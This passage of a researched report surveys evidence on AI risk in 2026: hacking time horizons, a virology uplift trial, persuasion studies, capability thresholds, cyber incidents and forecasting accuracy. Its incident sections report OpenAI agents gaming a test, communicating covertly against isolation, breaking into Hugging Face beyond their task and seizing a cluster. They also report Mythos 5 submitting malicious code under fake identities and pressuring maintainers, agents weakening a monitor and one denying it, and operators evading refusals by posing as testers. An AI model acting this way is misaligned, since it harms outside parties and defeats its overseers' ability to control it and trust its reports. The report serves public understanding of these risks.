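AISI has also measured time horizons on shorter hacking tasks, much as METR does for software. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used METR's method in a study with ten professional security experts.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
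|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026, for growth since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster of AISI's two trends. AISI declined to announce a new trend because its tests could no longer measure these models properly. Only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail. Few experts had timed themselves on those six tasks, and the two models' scores might also be an isolated jump rather than a new trend. The earlier trend is more robust, since leaving out any one model moved its 4.7-month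 estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. As of 25 November 2026, AISI's blog listed no later estimate.

The figures also depend on how much computation the testers allow. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare old and new ones, although it allowed up to 100 million on the cyber ranges. Without the limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a time horizon. In later work, AISI found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve, as well as how capable they look. It also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The exact doubling times are therefore uncertain, but two organisations using different tasks found rapid and accelerating growth.

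Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also catching up with the best closed models faster than before. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

### Novices in a virology laboratory

In biology, tests of AI on a computer and tests in a laboratory give conflicting results. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine biology with software, such as writing code for laboratory robots, and every agent did better than the median expert. AI models also seem to help people, at least with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026)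 cites a study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

None of this shows that a beginner could do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

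Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

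Hong and colleagues later combined results across all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group reached the step in 21 of them.

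### Whether newer models would change the result

A common explanation for the weak laboratory result is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a technique looks. If a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle, improving the written advice would not help much.

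But the mid-2025 models often gave participants incorrect advice, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. For example, the models gave incorrect advice on which materials and method to use at one stage, where a 2026 model gave the correct answer. This is the nearest thing to a comparison of model generations in laboratory biology, but it compares only the advice. A new trial would still have to show that more novices succeed with the newer model.

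The trial also gives some reason to doubt that practical skill is a strong barrier. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. However, about 94% of the participants failed to complete the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to try.

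Novices may also fail to get good advice from a model that could give it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22%, novices with AI models scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices may have used weaker models than the ones tested alone, but the difference suggests that users who can't ask the right question or recognise a wrong answer get much less from a model than it can provide. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology might get more, and the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

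The trial can't establish how dangerous the models of 2026 are, because its participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and the best models have improved considerably since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial may also understate the difficulty in some respects, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks.

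Newer trials have not filled the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the developer Reflection published in November, describes a small study in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift, but noted that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Such a sample can't rule out an effect. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

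Even a clear finding of uplift would not imply a proportional increase in danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

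### AI against debaters and canvassers

Persuasion is easier to test safely, because researchers can measure changes of opinion on ordinary subjects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Participants were not told whether their partner was human.

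The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters helped choose the topics and prepared for them in advance. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
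| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

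In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. People who had spoken to an AI or a canvasser were also no more generous when they received a new £1 bonus. A single conversation therefore does little to change minds permanently, though nobody tested repeated conversations.

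The experiments show that 2026 models can beat skilled people at this task, but although they included six models of different ages, they were not designed to measure progress between generations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI was no more persuasive than people on average, but those studies used different tests. If the advantage comes mostly from the number of claims the models make, better reasoning may add less to persuasion than it does to hacking. Participants were also paid to talk with a stranger, for a median of 14 minutes, whereas a campaign or a fraudster would first have to get people's attention.

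### Danger levels that developers set

Developers turn test results like these into decisions using *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a model rated Critical could open new ones. In cybersecurity, the High rating covers models that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The Critical rating covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

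OpenAI's cyber ratings for its new models rose from High to Critical during 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, was the first model that the company treated as High in cyber at launch (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI then restricted access to Astra's full cyber abilities.

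The seven months between the two ratings are a poor measure of how fast the ability grew. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex its High rating as a precaution, without establishing that the model met the definition, and nobody has shown how large the step from High to Critical is. A rating can also rise because a model solves every task in a test suite, which leaves its developer without evidence that the model falls short of the threshold. OpenAI took precautions over GPT-5 and biological weapons for similar reasons, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and Google also tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models could help with such weapons. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not prove that a model can provide this help.

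Developers set these thresholds themselves and decide when a model has crossed one. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical and judged that Astra met it. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to rate it low, but publicity can be a reason to rate it high. AISI's tests provide a partial check, but its work with Anthropic and OpenAI has depended on voluntary cooperation.

The choice of comparison can matter as much as the threshold. Reflection asked whether Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3 did, to find out how much risk the new release would add. This comparison has the same weakness as the staged release of GPT-2, because many small increases can add up to a great deal of help.

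The evidence on whether danger rises with capability differs greatly between these fields. In cyber, newer models are clearly better at attacking than older ones on the same tests, probably in part because a computer can check every step and no physical work is involved. In biology, the models' advice has improved, but it is not yet settled whether beginners can now do more in a laboratory. In persuasion, the evidence comes mainly from experiments with paid volunteers, and it shows more clearly that models are highly skilled than that they are improving.

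## Misuse and incidents outside tests

There is much more evidence of real harm from AI in computer crime than in fraud or propaganda, the main fears of 2019. Bengio and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that AI-made scams, blackmail and fake sexual images were well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity were scarce. They found that people were using AI to manipulate opinion, but not yet widely. The misuses that OpenAI listed for GPT-2 have occurred, but nobody can say whether they have increased in line with the models' capabilities.

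### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

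The company estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. In a case Anthropic had identified that June, people had still directed the operation closely.

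The campaign is good evidence that a 2025 model could do most of the work in an attack, but weak evidence about how much extra damage resulted. The 80 to 90% figure measures automation, not harm. The group was well funded and relied mostly on freely available tools, so it might have entered some of the same networks without AI. Claude also made extra work for the attackers by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

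### The first month after Mythos Preview

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, officials in several countries met with banks to assess the danger. A month later, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) found security specialists much calmer than policymakers. Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but thought the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. A researcher with early access said specialists had already been finding more bugs with AI than they could handle. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, noted that some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour and that most threats didn't involve AI at all.

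These specialists doubted that a model like Mythos Preview would immediately give criminals new powers. One quiet month is only weak evidence for their view, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model and few criminals could have used it. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street told a panel that the computing demands limiting the model's use would soon stop being a barrier.

On 11 May, Google announced that it had found a criminal group planning a large attack through a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes the group developed its exploit with AI, and says the discovery may have prevented the attack (*Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months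 away.

### What defenders repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 of the flaws to open-source projects, and that only 97 of those had confirmed fixes.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of repairs suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Outsiders had little information for months. Patrick Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for a security company, notes that Anthropic published a ledger of its findings in May and did not update it until about September.

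Defenders clearly achieved more than the 97 fixes. In April, version 150 of Firefox alone included 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to the technology site devtake. In October, Microsoft issued its largest software update, covering more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude. But nobody can tell from these totals how many attacks the fixes prevented, because attackers might never have found some of the flaws.

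### The attacks of autumn 2026

A run of serious security incidents led some specialists to call the month "Black October". The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* lists many of them. On 19 October, Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. Two days later, Microsoft said that a hacker had attacked hundreds of organisations with ARTEX, a free program that lets AI models carry out several stages of an intrusion.

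The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned in November that ARTEX let people with little technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours.

These cases come with numbers, but the numbers measure different things:

| Case | Published count | What remains unknown |
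|---|---|---|
| ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions | Personal information of about 67,000 people stolen | Financial losses |
| ARTEX attack through a cloud backup service | More than 2,250 customer organisations | How many the attackers entered |
| One criminal's AI agents | More than 100 companies | What the agents took or damaged |
| Flaws in PHP, a language used to build websites | Millions of attempted attacks | How many succeeded |

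The FBI wrote that the backup attack "enabled access" to the 2,250 organisations, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* describes that figure as attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. Of the four counts, only the one from South Korea is clearly of people harmed.

Sundararajan's *Black October* recounts that security researchers found the PHP flaws with the help of AI, and that details leaked before a fix was ready. About 70% of websites reportedly run PHP, and volunteers had to do much of the repair work in a hurry. Many sites went offline as a precaution, so the discovery caused disruption whether or not any attack succeeded.

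It is also easy to blame AI for attacks without good evidence. Hackers disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets that month, and many people suspected that they had used AI. Researchers used AI to write working attacks on the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6, so it could have helped the hackers, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it did.

Google's threat researchers reported increasingly serious uses of AI by attackers during 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that attackers were using AI to work more productively. In March, Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, still did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described "industrial-scale" use. In November, it reported the first case it had seen of attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws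 without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

Google's numbers also rose, though less evenly. Disclosures of new flaws and of attacks built on them nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Some of that increase reflects defenders' success, because flaws that researchers find and report also count as disclosures. The number of flaws still unknown to the software's maker rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged only about nine, and August accounts for most of the increase.

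A wave of AI-assisted attacks came about six months after the warning over Mythos Preview, but the attacks differed somewhat from those Anthropic had described. Anthropic feared models that could find unknown flaws, while Google says the break-ins it studied still depended on stolen passwords and software that users had not updated. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers made a similar point about an intrusion in the spring, which stood out for its speed and independence rather than any new technique.

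Most of the ARTEX attacks used models other than Mythos Preview, so withholding it could not have stopped them. The FBI found that attackers most often chose cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which had no visible safeguards when users described an attack as security testing. For this kind of harm, the capabilities of cheap, permissive models may matter more than those of the best model.

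### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and the models had fewer safeguards than its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

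METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate when they should have been isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

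The attack began as an attempt to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

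OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test material into a public collection. By 19 July, they had gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were not affected. The damage seems small compared with the access the agents gained, though neither OpenAI nor METR gives a cost for it.

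Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs. Agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this later that month. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

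METR's investigation is valuable because two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could read the agents' original reasoning. But they spent only six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards among the questions the investigators did not examine. The account of the damage therefore comes from OpenAI, which says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding.

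Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted on real systems. During a test by AISI in July, it created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real software project (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). The Center for AI Safety adds that the model tried to pressure the project's maintainers into accepting the code. The center also mentions a case in which two OpenAI agents weakened a system for monitoring misbehaviour, and one of them denied it.

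### Why withholding a model would not have helped

In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to deceive others. The July 2026 breach involved no attacker, and the main model behind it was not available to the public. A staged release can limit what outsiders do with a model, but it offers no protection while the developer is still training and testing the model. GPT-2 also produced only text, whereas OpenAI's agents in 2026 could run programs and act on what they found.

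Specialists disagree about what the breach means. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* also blames management, though Recorded Future sells security services and has an interest in how companies respond. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the breach "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

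Khlaaf and Cotra can both be right. Better isolation would probably have stopped the agents, and OpenAI has since promised it. But the same careless set-up would have mattered much less with GPT-4, which could not have found and combined so many flaws. OpenAI also observed that its models cheated in more complex ways as they improved. The breach therefore supports the danger claim in a limited sense, because mistakes that were once harmless do damage when models are more capable.

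### The argument that AI is a normal technology

In April 2025 Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that offers a general reason to doubt the danger claim. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because organisations, laws and habits take time to change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore think AI will transform society over decades, even if the models improve quickly.

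They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse mainly by making models refuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The best defences are therefore outside the model, such as email filters and better computer security, which AI can also strengthen. For accidents, they recommend methods that engineers already use, including monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs. They expect that people will not trust a system with important work if it behaves badly in unimportant work.

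The 2026 incidents support much of this advice. The Indian government's cybersecurity agency concluded in October that AI agents were exploiting conventional weaknesses, but faster and more thoroughly than people do. Updating software and protecting passwords would have blocked many of the attacks. Khlaaf's criticism of OpenAI is also an argument for ordinary engineering.

The essay's argument about slow adoption is weaker for criminals, who don't need a legal department's approval and can profit from a tool that fails often if each attempt is cheap. ARTEX's developer published it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August at the latest. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet, although some may have belonged to legitimate testers.

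Defenders face all the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. India's agency asked organisations to fix known, actively exploited flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. Many will find this hard. Most of the supermarket refrigeration systems that failed in France were older models that no longer received security updates. Slow adoption can increase harm when attackers adopt AI faster than defenders.

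The Hugging Face breach is a problem for the argument because it happened before anyone outside OpenAI could adopt the model. Trying a system on unimportant work first is sensible, but in this case the trial itself affected another company. Still, the damage was limited and both companies went on operating. None of the 2026 incidents comes close to the catastrophes that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unlikely. A forecast about decades also can't be confirmed or refuted after a year and a half.

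### What incident counts miss

Incident counts include only the incidents that someone notices and reports. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Google learned about the fully automated attacks because someone had left the attacker's server open to the internet, and a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy systems but could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere.

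Incident counts also depend on how much attention incidents get. The OECD's AI incident monitor draws on news articles. One entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), is an AI-written summary of news coverage of a Google report on many attacks from 2025 and 2026. An increase in such entries could reflect more attacks, more reporting or both.

Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether an increase came from better models or wider use. If break-ins triple in a year, three times as many attackers may be using AI, or the same number may be succeeding three times as often with a better model. To tell these cases apart, researchers would also need to count failed attempts, most of which go unreported.

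The number of AI-assisted attacks can rise even if the total number of attacks does not, because criminals who already know how to break into companies may switch to AI to save time. Comparing total losses from computer crime before and after the switch would measure added harm better than counting AI-assisted attacks, although changes in defences and in the number of possible targets also affect losses.

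When AI models cause no harm, it is hard to tell whether the danger was small or the safeguards worked. Repairs left the same doubt about the millennium bug. OpenAI's July test removed some of this uncertainty because the models ran with reduced safeguards, but for the same reason it provides little evidence of how often the public versions would do something similar.

METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples, so that they can explain why an incident happened as well as describe it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR's own investigators at OpenAI had full transcripts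 and help from staff, but they were asked to examine only how the agents behaved, and most of the records they read came from a single week.

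## Expert forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Nearly all scored AI forecasts are about capability, usually the best result on a named test by a named date. Almost no forecasts of harm have been scored, because people rarely state them precisely and many of the best-known ones run to 2030 or later. Predicting test scores well shows some understanding of the technology, but it is weaker evidence of good judgement about harm, because harm also depends on attackers, defences and laws.

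### Test scores forecast in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had built the MATH benchmark, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first set of forecasts with the results.

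| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Understanding short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

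The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. The forecasters had given very low probabilities to scores as high as the actual MATH and MMLU results.

The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. A single deadline is a poor test of a forecaster when one paper can raise the record by more than 40 points.

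Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the score actually reached in 2022.

The best forecasts for June 2023 were much closer. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked the predictions he had published in July 2022. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither would have surprised him. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their July 2022 median was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt calculated that combining the methods of two models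 that already existed when they made the forecast would give about 74%.

AI experts who talked to Steinhardt informally had expected even slower progress than Hypermind's forecasters did. But experts who made formal forecasts in 2022 seemed to be doing better than generalists. Steinhardt suspects people take more care when they write down numbers and can win a little money, though experts who volunteer a forecast may also be the ones most likely to be right.

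### The institute's tournament and panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters* (generalists with proven forecasting records) answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other risks. There were 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

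According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one purpose of the tournament was to learn whether people's accuracy on short-term questions is related to their views of long-term risk. Equal short-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer one group's estimate of long-term risk to the other's.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised both superforecasters and domain experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in 12 events given an 8.6% chance should happen, compared with one in 43 given a 2.3% chance. The experts' miss is therefore easier to excuse, although one question isn't enough to show which group understands AI better.

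Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel every month that includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The median expert predicted that models would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but they reached 33%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute took recent benchmark results as a sign that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

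A median also doesn't show how much the panel disagrees. In 2025 the institute asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

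Murphy and colleagues add that the vast majority of these forecasts are for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies predict. The panel underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to expect faster progress than its median forecast. But this doesn't show that the company heads are right, because the true pace could lie anywhere between that median and their predictions.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

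Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how the models of the time could lead to AI that automates its own research. When their group, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, so that a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. The group later revised the 65% figure upwards. It was grading its own work, but it had little to gain from finding that its predictions were too fast.

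*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, reports that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had also expected faster progress than occurred.

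Part of the difference comes from what people were forecasting. A benchmark record is the best result by any team, so it can only rise, and a forecaster who overlooks one promising method will guess too low. In a scenario, each event depends on the one before it, so a delay in one pushes back all the later ones. Moving every forecast earlier or later by a few years therefore won't correct both kinds.

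### Dates for human-level AI

Many forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, though the exact definition varies between forecasters. The institute's panel gave its latest dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Sarma and colleagues report Kokotajlo's dates and those from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers. The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions.

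| Forecasters | When they answered | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes every test on a fixed list | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures | Late 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes a harder list, which includes robotics | October 2032 |
| The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
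| The institute's experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The institute's 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive this century, so quoting it without that condition makes the panel's forecast look earlier than it is. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 given that it does, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% at some later date.

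Another reason Metaculus dates tend to be early is that the site replaces a broad idea with a list of tests, so that someone can settle the question. Passing the tests is probably easier than doing every job well. But a fixed list can delay an answer, because a single test that nobody runs will keep the question open. The site's date for weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, while models improved greatly.

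The largest gap in the table comes from a single survey. AI Impacts' respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but did not expect full automation of labour until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should be close together. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to wording, and elsewhere they say that full automation also requires the economy to adopt the machines. They also describe the 2047 milestone both as outperforming people at every task and as doing most professions as well as a typical person. Language models drafted most of their review, and human researchers checked and revised it. If careful readers can confuse these definitions, survey respondents probably do too.

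Some forecasts differ for reasons other than definitions. For its own modelling, AI Futures used a standard at least as demanding as the institute's, under which AI must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's date is still about 20 years earlier than that of the institute's experts. Most of that gap must come from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

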